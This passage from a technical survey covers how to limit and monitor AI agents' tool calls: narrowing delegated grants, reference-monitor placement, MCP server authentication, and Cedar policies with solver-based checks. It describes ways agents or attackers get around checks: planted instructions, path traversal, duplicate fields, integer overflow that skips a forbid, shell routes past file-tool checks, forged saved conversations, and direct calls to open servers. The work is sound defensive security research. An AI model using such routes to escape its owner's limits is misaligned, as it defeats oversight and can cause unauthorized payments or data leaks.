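- For a regular expression, the new expression must be identical, or the new constraint must be one exact value that matches the old expression.
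- For a condition written in CEL, a small expression language, the new condition must consist of the old one in brackets followed by `&&` ("and") and further clauses, each in its own brackets.

The brackets matter because `&&` binds more tightly than `||` ("or"). Without brackets around the added condition, a sub-agent could extend `amount <= 500` to `(amount <= 500) && to_approved || true`, which starts with the old condition but permits everything.

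These rules are fast, need no solver and give the same result everywhere. They also refuse many harmless changes, since any pair of constraint types that the draft doesn't list counts as a failure. They are meant never to accept a widening, but the March 2026 version accepts one. It defines `*` as matching any characters except a path separator, yet accepts `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*`. By that definition, only the new pattern matches `/data/reports/q3.pdf`. The definition of `*` is probably the mistake, since the draft elsewhere describes the old pattern as covering the full `/data` subtree.

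Rules that check each argument separately can also accept a new grant that is wider than the old one. Suppose the parent may send a summary to alice or a full invoice to bob. A new grant for "a summary or a full invoice, to alice or bob" has the same documents and the same recipients, but it lets alice receive the full invoice. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that checking arguments one by one is safe only if the old grant doesn't restrict how they are combined. If it does, the SchemaCaps software asks the user instead of deciding.

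The third method uses an SMT solver to compare what two grants mean, so it can recognise a narrowing however differently they are worded. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes such a tool for AWS's older policy language. The tool translates each policy into a formula that is true when at least one "allow" statement matches the request and no "deny" statement does.

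One example compares two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the first is narrower. The reverse isn't true, because the second policy also lets the general public read the class roster and everything else in the folder. Wildcard patterns make the comparison very hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), but in practice the tool settled 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds.

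A solver can still run out of time, and no program can settle every case for some languages, including JSON Schema, the format in which MCP servers describe their tools' arguments. If the result is "unknown", the system has to treat the change as an expansion. A wrong "yes" is worse because it lets an expansion pass as a narrowing. Ameur and colleagues tested an existing comparison library on 314 generated pairs in which the new schema was not contained in the old, and it wrongly reported containment for 37. After they rewrote one troublesome case and added a random search for counterexamples, there were no wrong reports of containment. This is good evidence of correctness but not a proof, whereas Cedar's developers have proved that their translation into formulas is correct.

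The bookkeeping grant shows how the methods differ. Suppose the parent may mail alice or bob, and may pay up to 500 at a time against an invoice number matching the regular expression `INV-[0-9]+`.

| Request for the sub-agent | Intersection | Niyikiza's rules | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail alice | Grants it | Accept | Accepts |
| Mail alice or carol | Grants alice only | Refuse | Refuses, and gives `to = carol` as the reason |
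| Pay exactly 100 or 200 | Grants it | Refuse: no rule compares a list with a range | Accepts |
| Invoice numbers matching `INV-2026[0-9]+` | Grants it by testing both expressions | Refuse: the expressions differ | Accepts, unless it runs out of time |

Intersection seems the best default for passing authority to sub-agents, because it doesn't require comparing two grants, which could be done incorrectly. A solver is more useful for checking whether a policy is safe after a person or a language model has rewritten it.

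### Changes that look like narrowings

Adding a condition to a permission narrows it, but adding a condition to an exception does the opposite:

```
permit payments to approved suppliers, unless the supplier is overseas
permit payments to approved suppliers, unless the supplier is overseas

and the amount is over 100
```

The second version permits overseas payments of up to 100, even though it is longer and looks stricter. Each "not" or "unless" reverses the effect of whatever is inside it. Niyikiza's draft avoids this problem by requiring every negated constraint to stay unchanged. This rule blocks changing "not a or b" to "not a", which would allow b, but it also blocks changing it to "not a, b or c", which would be harmless.

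Removing a rule can also widen a policy, if the rule was a prohibition. In Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides every permission, whereas an "unless" clause limits only the permission it belongs to. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing service where owners can see all their own photos and other users can see only public ones. When a developer splits up the policy and adds a separate rule that forbids access to private photos, owners lose access to their own private photos. Moving the restriction into an "unless" clause on the rule for other users restores the owners' access. The developer intended that result, but the same change to an agent's grant would widen it.

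Special values for "everything" cause a different kind of error. *capability* (2026), a Go software package for limiting agents, represents a grant as a list of action names and has a special grant called `AllowAll`, whose list is empty. A program that simply intersects the lists would combine `AllowAll` with a grant to read files and get nothing, so the package has a separate operation that handles `AllowAll`. That error is safe because it only removes permissions, but the same intersection is dangerous in systems where an empty list means "no restriction". There, intersecting a grant to write to alice with a grant to write to bob gives an empty list of recipients, and the agent may then write to anyone. In *capability*, a bug that loses the grant also removes all limits, because an agent that runs with no grant attached can do everything, even though an empty grant denies everything.

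A policy can also permit more without any change to its text. The bookkeeping agent may pay approved suppliers, so its permitted set grows whenever someone adds a supplier to the register. The permitted set therefore depends on both the policy `P` and the data `d`, and can be written `A(P, d)`. Cedar's comparison covers all possible requests and stored data, so a "less permissive" verdict means that `A(P', d) ⊆ A(P, d)` for every register `d`. Both policies are compared on the same register, so the verdict doesn't cover changes to the register itself. An agent that can edit the register can expand its own authority, and the owner has to restrict changes to such data as carefully as changes to the grant.

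Tools change as well. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server, had a tool that took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell. Every old call still worked, but a policy written to check command text for one shell no longer determined what might run. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 580 schema changes that kept all old calls valid. Of these, 412 let the agent supply something new, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects authority, such as a destination address. The cases came mostly from a few servers, so they don't give a rate for MCP servers in general. None of the six clients and scanners whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompted the user to re-approve a widened tool.

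Their proposed rule requires approval only if the new schema might allow something the old one did not. On the same releases, it would have required approval 645 times, compared with 1,197 for a rule that requires it after every schema change. It can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if the schema stays the same. Zhang and Zhang describe a case in which a coding agent is allowed to edit files and run tests, and the surrounding software adds a network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to that service. The monitor detects only a permitted local test, so it approves the run every time the agent repeats it.

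### Narrowing over time and along a chain

The induction covers two situations that need different handling in practice. In the first, a single agent's policy changes during a task, and each new version replaces the last. In the second, a parent agent gives a sub-agent less authority than it has itself, and both grants remain in force.

When a policy changes, the designer must choose what each new version has to be narrower than. Progent uses the current version, so an update that cuts too much leaves the agent stuck until someone approves an expansion. Zhang and Zhang instead fix a ceiling when the user issues the grant. The agent's active authority can fall below the ceiling and rise again on evidence such as passed tests, but the system intersects every proposal with the ceiling. If the agent can produce that evidence itself, so can an attacker who controls it, and the ceiling is then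 the only guaranteed limit on the agent's authority.

Narrowing each grant in a chain doesn't limit their total when several are in use at once. For example, two budgets of 300 under a parent with 500 add up to 600. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of all sub-agents working at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left. The accounting must also be atomic, with the balance check and the reservation of money done in one step. Otherwise two sub-agents could both check the balance before either has spent anything.

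A parent's grant may also narrow after the parent has delegated. Suppose the owner stops the bookkeeping agent from mailing alice, but its sub-agent already holds a grant to do so. The sub-agent's grant was narrower than the parent's when issued but no longer is. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) handles this by separating the bound that a chain of grants establishes from the authority an agent can use at a given moment, which may be smaller than that bound but never larger. To apply this to the sub-agent, the monitor has to check each call against both the grant the sub-agent presents and the current version of every grant above that one in the chain.

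## The reference monitor: where each tool call is checked

A grant limits only the actions that the reference monitor checks, so the monitor's placement determines which of an agent's actions the grant covers.

### One call through a monitor

Suppose the bookkeeping agent requests `pay_supplier(payee="Northgate Paper", amount=700)` when its limit is 500. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a monitor that handles such calls, the Open Agent Passport (OAP). It works in six steps:

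1. The framework that runs the agent loop calls a function named `before_tool_call` and waits. The tool can't start until the function returns a decision.
2. OAP parses the arguments against a schema, which lists the fields a payment needs and their types. It refuses a call that lacks a field or has text where a number belongs.
3. It attaches an identity by looking up the agent's passport, a signed record of who the agent is, what it may do and within what limits. The identity must not come from the model's output, because an attacker who controls the output could then name a more powerful agent.
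4. It evaluates the policy. The passport has to be active and include payments, and OAP then tests each rule for payments. A rule is a condition for refusal, such as `amount > limits.max_per_tx`.
5. It releases the call if no condition holds. Here 700 is over the limit, so it blocks the call. It also blocks any call for which it has no rules, and every call if the authorization service is down.
6. It returns a reason code, `oap.limit_exceeded`, with a sentence of explanation, and signs a log entry.

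How the monitor explains a blocked call affects how much work the agent gets done. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that tells the agent which action did not happen and that the rest of the user's request still stands. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions, the agent completed 69.5% of user tasks under attack, compared with 59.8% without a defence. An undefended agent often drops the user's task once it follows the planted instructions, and the notice returns some of these runs to the user's task. An attacker can learn the policy's limits from such messages, but a sound policy doesn't depend on keeping them secret.

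OAP took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision in 1,000 requests to its hosted service, not counting the network trip. Running it locally took 174 milliseconds because each check started a separate Python process. Both times are short compared with the seconds a model needs to choose its next call.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops OAP, also reports a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers. With a loose policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. With the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and a 5,000-dollar prize went unclaimed. But the passport under the strictest policy had no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so OAP would have refused an honest transfer too. The contest therefore doesn't establish how well a policy that permits useful work would resist these attempts. Under the loose policy, the model declined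 to request the transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, which gives some idea of how often it refuses without help from the policy.

### When the monitor and the tool read a call differently

If a monitor checks only that a path begins with `/invoices/`, it approves `/invoices/../payroll/june.pdf`, and the file tool then opens the payroll. The monitor ran and the owner's rule was right, but the monitor didn't resolve the `..` to find which file the tool would open.

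Resolving the dots in the monitor fixes this case, but there are others like it:

- In `/invoices/%2e%2e/payroll/june.pdf`, the dots are in the encoded form that web addresses use. A monitor that doesn't decode them finds an odd folder name, while a tool that does decode them leaves the invoices folder.
- `/invoices/latest.pdf` may be a link to a payroll file, which nobody can tell from the text.
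- `{"amount": 100, "amount": 5000}` gives the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last.
- A file may have a name that starts with a dash, such as `--force`. The monitor takes it for a name, and a command-line program takes it for an option.

The general remedy is to interpret the call once and give the tool the result instead of the original text. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes that the software build a complete representation of the request, freeze it, authorize it and then execute exactly that. A signature on the request may not be enough. For example, DPoP, a standard that ties a token to its holder's key, covers a request's method and address but not its body, where the tool's arguments usually are.

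Agent libOS, Zhang's runtime, converts file paths to a standard form before checking them. It checks them again immediately before the operation, because another program could have replaced a folder with a link since the first check. Before changing a Git repository, the agent must present a token that summarises the repository's state when the agent last read it. The runtime locks the repository, compares the token with the current state, and refuses the change if they differ.

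Converting values to a standard form can itself cause a mismatch. To decide whether a value came from a trusted source, KAIROS converts it to lower case, removes the spaces and looks for a match. If the user's task names `Report.txt`, an attacker's `report.txt` would count as trusted, although many systems treat these as different files.

### Three old requirements, applied to agents

Anderson required a reference monitor to run on every reference, to resist tampering, and to be small enough to analyse completely. Agents often fail the first requirement. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell, because the check was part of the file tool and did not apply to the whole process. Uchibeke concedes that OAP has a similar dependence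 and can be bypassed if the framework doesn't call the hook every time.

Tampering is a risk because coding agents usually run under the user's own account. If the monitor's settings are in an ordinary file owned by that user, an agent with a shell can edit them, so something outside the agent has to protect them. Saved conversations need the same protection, because all three coding agents accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user when they resumed the session. A monitor that reads the conversation to find out what the user approved would also accept the forgery.

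Li and colleagues conclude that rules in the model's prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria. A second language model that checks the first one's calls runs outside the agent, but it is far too large to analyse, and some of its input comes from the agent it is checking.

Small policy engines do better on the third requirement. OAP's rules contain only comparisons and tests of list membership, with no loops, so every evaluation ends. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) wrote the engine in *Tether* in Lean, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the monitor's records unchanged. But Tether also depends on the operating system's kernel, a system-call tracer, a file-system driver, a network proxy and the code that interprets the trace, none of which the proofs cover.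 The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, far more than the operating system that Anderson found too large to analyse. Designers of agent monitors can realistically verify the decision, but they have to trust the software that delivers calls to the engine.

### Where to put the monitor

| Place | What it can check | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| A library in the agent's process | Tool names, typed arguments, the user and task | Shell programs, generated code, any tool that skips the library |
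| A network proxy | The destination of each connection, and its contents if the proxy can decrypt them | Changes to local files, connections by another route |
| A gateway in front of tool servers | The names and arguments of calls to those servers | Built-in file and shell tools, direct connections to a server |
| The operating system or a virtual machine | File operations and connections by every program inside | What an operation means to the business, what a remote service does next |

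A library has the best information about what a call is for. OAP uses one, FORGE adds its checks by instrumenting the agent's code, and Progent offers two ways to connect it to an agent. But when the permitted tool is a shell, the library can't tell from a command like `python report.py` what the script will do. *CARE* (2026) rewrites shell commands in a standard form before checking them and passes uncertain cases to a language model. This catches some disguised commands, but a command's text doesn't always determine its effect. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies the company's inventory over it, and then leaks the inventory by running the same upload command again.

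Agent libOS keeps the library but moves the check down to the operation that touches the resource. Every tool that writes a file uses the same write operation, so a tool the agent has just written goes through the same check as a built-in one. Zhang also ran the 33 scripted test tasks on simpler designs. With a plain wrapper around each tool, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorized, and with a wrapper that asked for confirmation, 20 of 64 were. The full runtime had none. The wrappers were deliberately basic, so these results demonstrate the failure but don't measure how often it happens in products that use wrappers. Removing the approval step from the full runtime still produced no unauthorized effects, so the tests don't show that this step was necessary.

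An agent that is allowed to start ordinary programs can still get around the design's checks. For Git, Agent libOS offers only a fixed set of typed operations with no free-form arguments, because Git's options and configuration files can launch other programs. But an agent with separate permission to run an interpreter can start Git from there and avoid these restrictions. Zhang says the runtime isn't a kernel sandbox and recommends running such programs in a container or virtual machine.

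A network proxy can check connections from any program, including those a script starts, if the system forces all traffic through it. However, it can usually read only the destination. To enforce a rule about an email's recipient or a payment's amount, it has to decrypt the traffic and parse the service's protocol. Otherwise, it can't allow mail to alice while blocking mail to a stranger.

A gateway, such as Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, receives calls to tool servers in structured form. It runs outside the agent's process, so the agent can't edit it. It doesn't receive calls to tools built into the agent, such as file editing in a coding agent, because those calls never leave the machine. It also can't control what a server does after receiving a call. Silverlock points out that a remote tool server has its own access to other systems and its own internet connections, which someone has to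 control separately.

Checks at the operating system level also cover generated code, because a script and a tool call look alike there. KAIROS, the system built by Hempel and colleagues, runs the agent in a small virtual machine that connects to the outside only through a shared folder, a decrypting network proxy and the user's terminal. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and about 1.2 milliseconds to a network request. KAIROS logs traffic to the company that hosts the model but always lets it through, on the assumption that this company isn't working with the attacker.

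The cost of this position is that the monitor has to reconstruct meaning. It can stop a program from opening a payroll file, but a payment of 700 appears as one more web request to the bank. The researchers handle this differently:

- KAIROS applies a policy about trusted sources and sensitive data, and a language model decides the cases that the policy leaves open. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. However, the benchmark's tools exist only in memory and touch no files or network, so the team fed the calls to KAIROS through an adapter. The result supports the way KAIROS decides and is no test of the virtual machine.
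- Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds its network requests, works out from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It stopped every attack in scope on two sets of coding tasks, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope leaves out attacks through databases and background services, whose state Tether can't trace, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data.
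- *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them and has a language model judge those that a prepared profile doesn't cover. It can extend one approval to everything below a folder and reuse it for the rest of the run. A single mistaken approval could therefore open the whole folder, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in saved results.

Combining positions helps if the monitors are in series. A call that has to pass two monitors with policies `P` and `Q` can cause only effects in `A(P) ∩ A(Q)`, the set that both permit. Wei and Xiong prove this for a chain of monitors of any length. They also prove that the limit loosens whenever a later monitor's language can't express one of the restrictions. If the monitors are on separate routes, the agent can choose its route, so it can cause anything in the union `A(P) ∪ A(Q)`. For example, an agent that has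 an unchecked shell alongside a strict gateway can still do whatever the shell can do.

The sensible arrangement for an agent with a shell is a monitor that interprets typed calls, inside a boundary that blocks every other way out. Silverlock recommends pairing tool and network checks this way because a fault in one is unlikely to disable the other. Both checks still depend on the same policy and state, so they must refuse everything when those are unavailable.

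### Tool servers that anyone can call

A gateway works only if the servers behind it reject calls from anywhere else. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how many servers ask callers for any credentials. They searched two indexes of internet-connected machines for traces of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

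| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's payment tool is on a server in the first row, behind a gateway that refuses payments over 500. The planted text makes the agent open a shell and send a payment request for 700 straight to the server's address. The server cannot distinguish this request from one the gateway approved, so it pays. A stranger who finds the address can do the same without the agent. The direct route has no policy, so the union of the two routes' permitted sets contains every payment the server can make.

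The 40.55% figure is a reliable measure of how many servers are open, but a poor measure of how much harm they could cause. Zhou and colleagues sampled the open servers at random and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, and anybody could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

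*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found a lower share in a smaller survey in July 2026. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials. The surveys drew on different sources, and the population changes quickly. Three days later, 41.6% of those 464 servers were gone. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but this figure probably overstates the problem because it includes servers protected by a token or key and leaves out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. The paper also counts 687 tools that run shell commands and require no credentials. An agent that can reach one of these can run commands on somebody else's machine, where none of the agent owner's monitors run.

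The MCP specification describes how a server should use OAuth but leaves its use optional. Requiring a login is not enough. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, though they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have done better. An agent that holds a valid token for the payment server can also still bypass the gateway. Wei and Xiong therefore give the credentials to a separate custodian, which makes the approved call on the agent's behalf. The server accepts only the custodian's credentials, so the agent has no valid credentials to use if it connects directly.

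## Cedar: writing the policy and proving that a change only narrows it

Closing the other routes to a tool forces every call through the monitor, which needs rules for deciding which calls to allow. An owner can write these rules in Cedar and have an SMT solver prove that a new version allows nothing the old one denied.

### Permits, forbids and the decision rule

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is acting, the action is the operation, and the resource is what the operation applies to. The context is a record of other details, such as a payment amount. Principals, actions and resources are entities, each with a type and a name, as in `Supplier::"northgate"`. An entity can have attributes and belong to groups. The application stores these attributes and group memberships and gives Cedar the relevant ones with each request.

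A policy starts with its effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`. Next comes its scope, which can limit the principal, action and resource. Optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions. In Cedar, the bookkeeping grant might look like this:

```
// read
permit (
  principal == Agent::"bookkeeper",
  action == Action::"read_file",
  resource in Folder::"invoices"
);

// mail
permit (
  principal == Agent::"bookkeeper",
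  action == Action::"send_mail",
  resource
) when {
  resource == Person::"alice" || resource == Person::"bob"
};

// pay
permit (
  principal == Agent::"bookkeeper",
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource in Group::"approved_suppliers"
) when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.spent + context.amount <= 500
};

// hold
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource
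) when {
  resource.on_hold
};
```

The operator `in` tests membership at any depth, so `read` also covers files in `/invoices/2026/`. The test uses the folder data, not the path's text, so `/invoices/../payroll/june.pdf` fails, provided the monitor resolves the path to a file before building the request. In `pay`, the monitor supplies `context.spent`, the total the agent has already paid. The policy requires `context.amount > 0` because Cedar's integers can be negative, and a "payment" of -400 would otherwise pass and might lower the running total. The `hold` policy, added to the grant, applies to suppliers whose invoices the finance team is disputing.

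*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the decision rule. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit is true and no forbid is true. Otherwise it denies the request. Here are two payment requests under the bookkeeping grant, made after the agent has spent 100. Both suppliers are approved, but Harbour Print is on hold.

| Policy | Pay 300 to Northgate Paper | Pay 50 to Harbour Print |
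|---|---|---|
| `read` | false (different action) | false (different action) |
| `mail` | false (different action) | false (different action) |
| `pay` | true (100 + 300 is within 500) | true (100 + 50 is within 500) |
| `hold` | false | true |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

If the agent tried to pay 450 to Northgate Paper, no policy would be satisfied, and Cedar would deny the payment by default. Cedar also returns the policies that determined each decision, so the monitor can log the reason. Here they are `pay` for the first payment and `hold` for the second.

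Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy has no side effects, so every evaluation ends and the order of the policies doesn't matter. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove that Cedar always denies a request that satisfies a forbid policy, and allows a request only if it satisfies a permit policy. They also compared Cedar with two other authorization languages, OpenFGA and Rego, on three example applications, two of which came from OpenFGA. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

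### When a forbid fails to block

Evaluating a policy can also end in an error, for instance when a condition refers to an attribute that an entity doesn't have. Cedar then ignores that policy and decides using the others. Ignoring a permit can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a forbid can let a request through. If nobody has filled in `on_hold` for Harbour Print, the `hold` policy ends in an error, `pay` is still true, and Cedar allows the payment.

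The blog One Cloud Please describes a forbid policy that checked whether a call came from an administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the application omitted the field `viaAdminNetwork` instead of setting it to false. The forbid therefore failed with an error on those calls, and Cedar allowed them because a permit also applied.

According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying every request that causes an error. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing everything if the 101st had a fault. Cedar reports the errors along with its decision, so the application can still refuse the request. A monitor for agents probably should refuse, because users soon notice a refused call, whereas a prohibition skipped because of an error may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

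Most such errors are avoidable if the owner checks the policies against a schema before using them. The schema lists the entity types, their attributes and the form of each request. For suppliers it might contain this line:

```
entity Supplier in [Group] { on_hold?: Bool };
```

The question mark makes `on_hold` optional, so Cedar's validator would reject the `hold` policy because it reads the attribute without first testing that it exists. The validator would also reject a misspelling such as `resource.onhold`.

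Passing the validator doesn't settle what a missing value should mean. The obvious repair, `when { resource has on_hold && resource.on_hold }`, is valid, but it still lets the agent pay a supplier with no entry. A safer version forbids the payment unless the record confirms that the supplier is not on hold:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource
) unless {
  resource has on_hold && resource.on_hold == false
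};
```

The guarantee has exceptions. According to Cedar's guide to validation, validation is separate from authorization, and by default the application is responsible for sending requests and data that fit the schema. Even for well-typed data, the validator doesn't rule out two kinds of error: reading an attribute of a missing entity, and computing a sum too large for the 64 bits in which Cedar stores whole numbers.

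An attacker who controls a tool's arguments might be able to cause the second of these errors on purpose. Suppose the owner permits all payments and writes the limit as a prohibition, `forbid ... when { context.spent + context.amount > 500 }`. After one small payment, the attacker makes the agent request the largest number Cedar can hold, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. The addition overflows, so Cedar skips the forbid and allows the payment. A bank would reject that amount, but a tool that exports records might treat a huge number as "all of them". In the `pay` policy above, the same overflow leads to a refusal because the limit is part of a permit. Numeric limits are therefore safer in permits, although no permit added later can override a forbid. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates policies into formulas, can check whether any input would make a policy cause an error, including overflow.

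### Cedar at Amazon's gateway

AWS uses Cedar to control agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Agents send their MCP tool calls through AgentCore Gateway, which checks each call against the owner's policies and forwards only those that pass.

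The owner doesn't have to write a schema. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains how the gateway generates one from the descriptions that MCP servers give of their tools. Each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become typed fields of `context.input`. An integer argument becomes a Cedar whole number, for example, and text becomes a string. The gateway itself is the resource. The payment policy might then look like this, with the gateway's full identifier shortened:

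```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
) when {
  principal.id == "bookkeeper" &&
  ["northgate", "harbour"].contains(context.input.payee) &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The principal's identity comes from a signed login token that the model cannot change, whereas the payee and amount come from the model's tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates this distinction with a discount for "Platinum" customers. The customer's tier comes from the token, so planted text cannot raise it. The model supplies the order details, and the policy limits them.

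The generated schema is convenient but less expressive than one written for the task. Policy authors cannot add their own entity types, so the gateway version has no suppliers' group and lists the payees in the policy. It also has no folders. A rule about files has to match the text of the path, for example with `context.input.path like "/invoices/*"`, and `/invoices/../payroll/june.pdf` matches that pattern. The owner therefore needs the tool to reject such paths or software in front of the gateway to resolve them. The schema also has no field for the amount already spent, so this policy limits each payment to 500 but not the total.

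When an owner attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore also analyses them as a set and refuses the operation if it finds certain logical errors. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". In another example, a permit allows gold customers refunds under 100, but a forbid blocks refunds under 500 for gold and platinum customers, which cancels the permit completely. AgentCore can also use a language model to draft policies from an English description, and the same checks apply to those policies.

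An agent usually requests a list of tools before calling any. AgentCore uses partial evaluation to leave out tools that the agent could never use. This means evaluating the policies with the known parts of the request filled in and the rest left as unknowns. When the bookkeeping agent requests the list, the gateway has the principal and can try each action, but it doesn't have the arguments yet. For `add_supplier`, every permit evaluates to false whatever the arguments are, so the gateway omits the tool. For `pay_supplier`, the conditions on payee and amount remain undecided, so the tool stays on the list.

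The protection comes from the gateway, which checks every call whether or not the tool was on the list. AWS argues that the model can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists, but planted text can supply the name. The shorter list is still useful because it keeps the agent from planning around tools it can't use.

The check covers only tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts, which are prepared instructions, and resources, which are data for an agent to read. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway always allows requests for both. If a server offers the payroll as an MCP resource, the agent can read it through the gateway even if no Cedar policy permits it. For the policies to cover all reading, the owner has to connect only servers that offer their data through tools.

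### How Cedar Analysis compares two policies

Cedar Analysis, AWS's open-source comparison tool, works as follows:

1. It type-checks both sets against the schema, since the translation into formulas works only for well-typed policies.
2. It takes one combination of principal type, action and resource type that the schema allows, and repeats the remaining steps for each of the others.
3. It replaces the request and the entity data with unknowns. A payment's amount becomes an unknown 64-bit number. Group membership becomes an unknown function from each entity to the set of groups that contain it.
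4. It translates each policy into a formula whose value can be true, false or an error. It then joins these formulas by the decision rule: at least one permit is true and no forbid is true.
5. It adds constraints that keep the group data realistic.
6. It runs an SMT solver to search for a request and entity data that the new set allows and the old set denies.

If the solver proves that no such case exists, the change only narrows the policy. If it finds one, the tool converts the solver's values into an ordinary request and the accompanying entity data, so the owner can see a specific call that the change would newly allow.

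Step 5 prevents false alarms. Without it, the solver could place team A inside team B and team B inside team A, and report a counterexample that no real organisation could produce. Cutler and colleagues apply the constraints only to the limited number of entities a policy can refer to, such as the principal, the resource and the groups named in the policy, so a solver can always decide the problem in principle. Ruling out such loops for every possible team would require a "for all" formula, which can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown".

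AWS's discount example shows what the comparison can catch. An online shop's agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition to the exception. In this shortened form of the rule, `-` marks the old exception and `+` the new one:

```
  when   { quantity >= 50 }
- unless { products.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) }
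+ unless { products.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) && quantity > 200 }
```

Let `q` be the quantity, and let `L` mean that the order contains a limited-edition product. The two versions and the solver's question are then:

```
old:              q >= 50  and  not L
new:              q >= 50  and  not (L and q > 200)

new and not old:  L  and  q >= 50  and  q <= 200
```

The last line follows because an order of at least 50 items fails the old rule only if `L` is true, in which case the new rule allows it only when `q` is at most 200. Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items is therefore a counterexample, since the new policy grants it a discount that the old one refused. AWS uses an order of 73 items.

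The developer may have wanted to block large orders as well as limited editions. That needs "or" (`||`) in place of "and" (`&&`) inside the exception. The new rule would be `q >= 50 and not L and q <= 200`. It implies the old rule, but the old rule doesn't imply it, so the solver would find no counterexample and the change would count as a narrowing.

The same policy set has a permit for refunds under 500, which the developer did not change. The tool gives a separate result for each action. It rates the new set as equivalent for refunds but more permissive for bulk discounts. A system that accepts only narrowings would reject the whole update because of the bulk discount result.

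Anyone who builds this test into software has to get the direction right. Cedar's symbolic compiler has a function called `implies?`, which takes two policy sets and checks that the second allows everything the first allows. To prove a narrowing, the new set must come first:

```
implies?(new, old)    new allows nothing that old denies
implies?(old, new)    new still allows everything old allowed
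```

With the arguments swapped, the test would accept every expansion that keeps the old permissions and refuse any real reduction.

The inputs should also be complete policy sets. If an owner deletes the `hold` policy from the bookkeeping grant, a policy-by-policy comparison misses the problem because each remaining policy is unchanged. Comparing the whole sets finds a payment to Harbour Print that the new set allows and the old set denied.

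Progent runs a similar solver check on policies written in its own language while the agent is working. With Cedar, a developer would have to write the program that calls `implies?` before each update and keeps the old policies if the check fails.

### SymCert and the proof behind the comparison

A mistake in the translation could make the tool approve a change that expands permissions. The translation must cover every Cedar operator and reproduce how errors spread through a condition. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that this part of the code caused subtle bugs during development, which were found through work on the proofs.

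SymCert is a framework in Lean for building analyses of Cedar policies and proving them correct. An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds for all well-formed requests and data. It is complete if every counterexample it reports is real. A narrowing check must be sound to be secure, because an unsound check could miss a change that expands permissions. Completeness keeps the agent useful, because false alarms would block harmless updates. Torlak notes that AWS's solver-based tool for its older policy language (described by Backes and colleagues) is sound but not complete.

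Torlak verified five analyses from a service that AWS runs. For policy sets `C1` and `C2`, they check whether:

- `C1` denies every request;
- `C1` allows every request;
- `C2` allows everything that `C1` allows;
- `C1` and `C2` allow the same requests;
- no request is allowed by both `C1` and `C2`.

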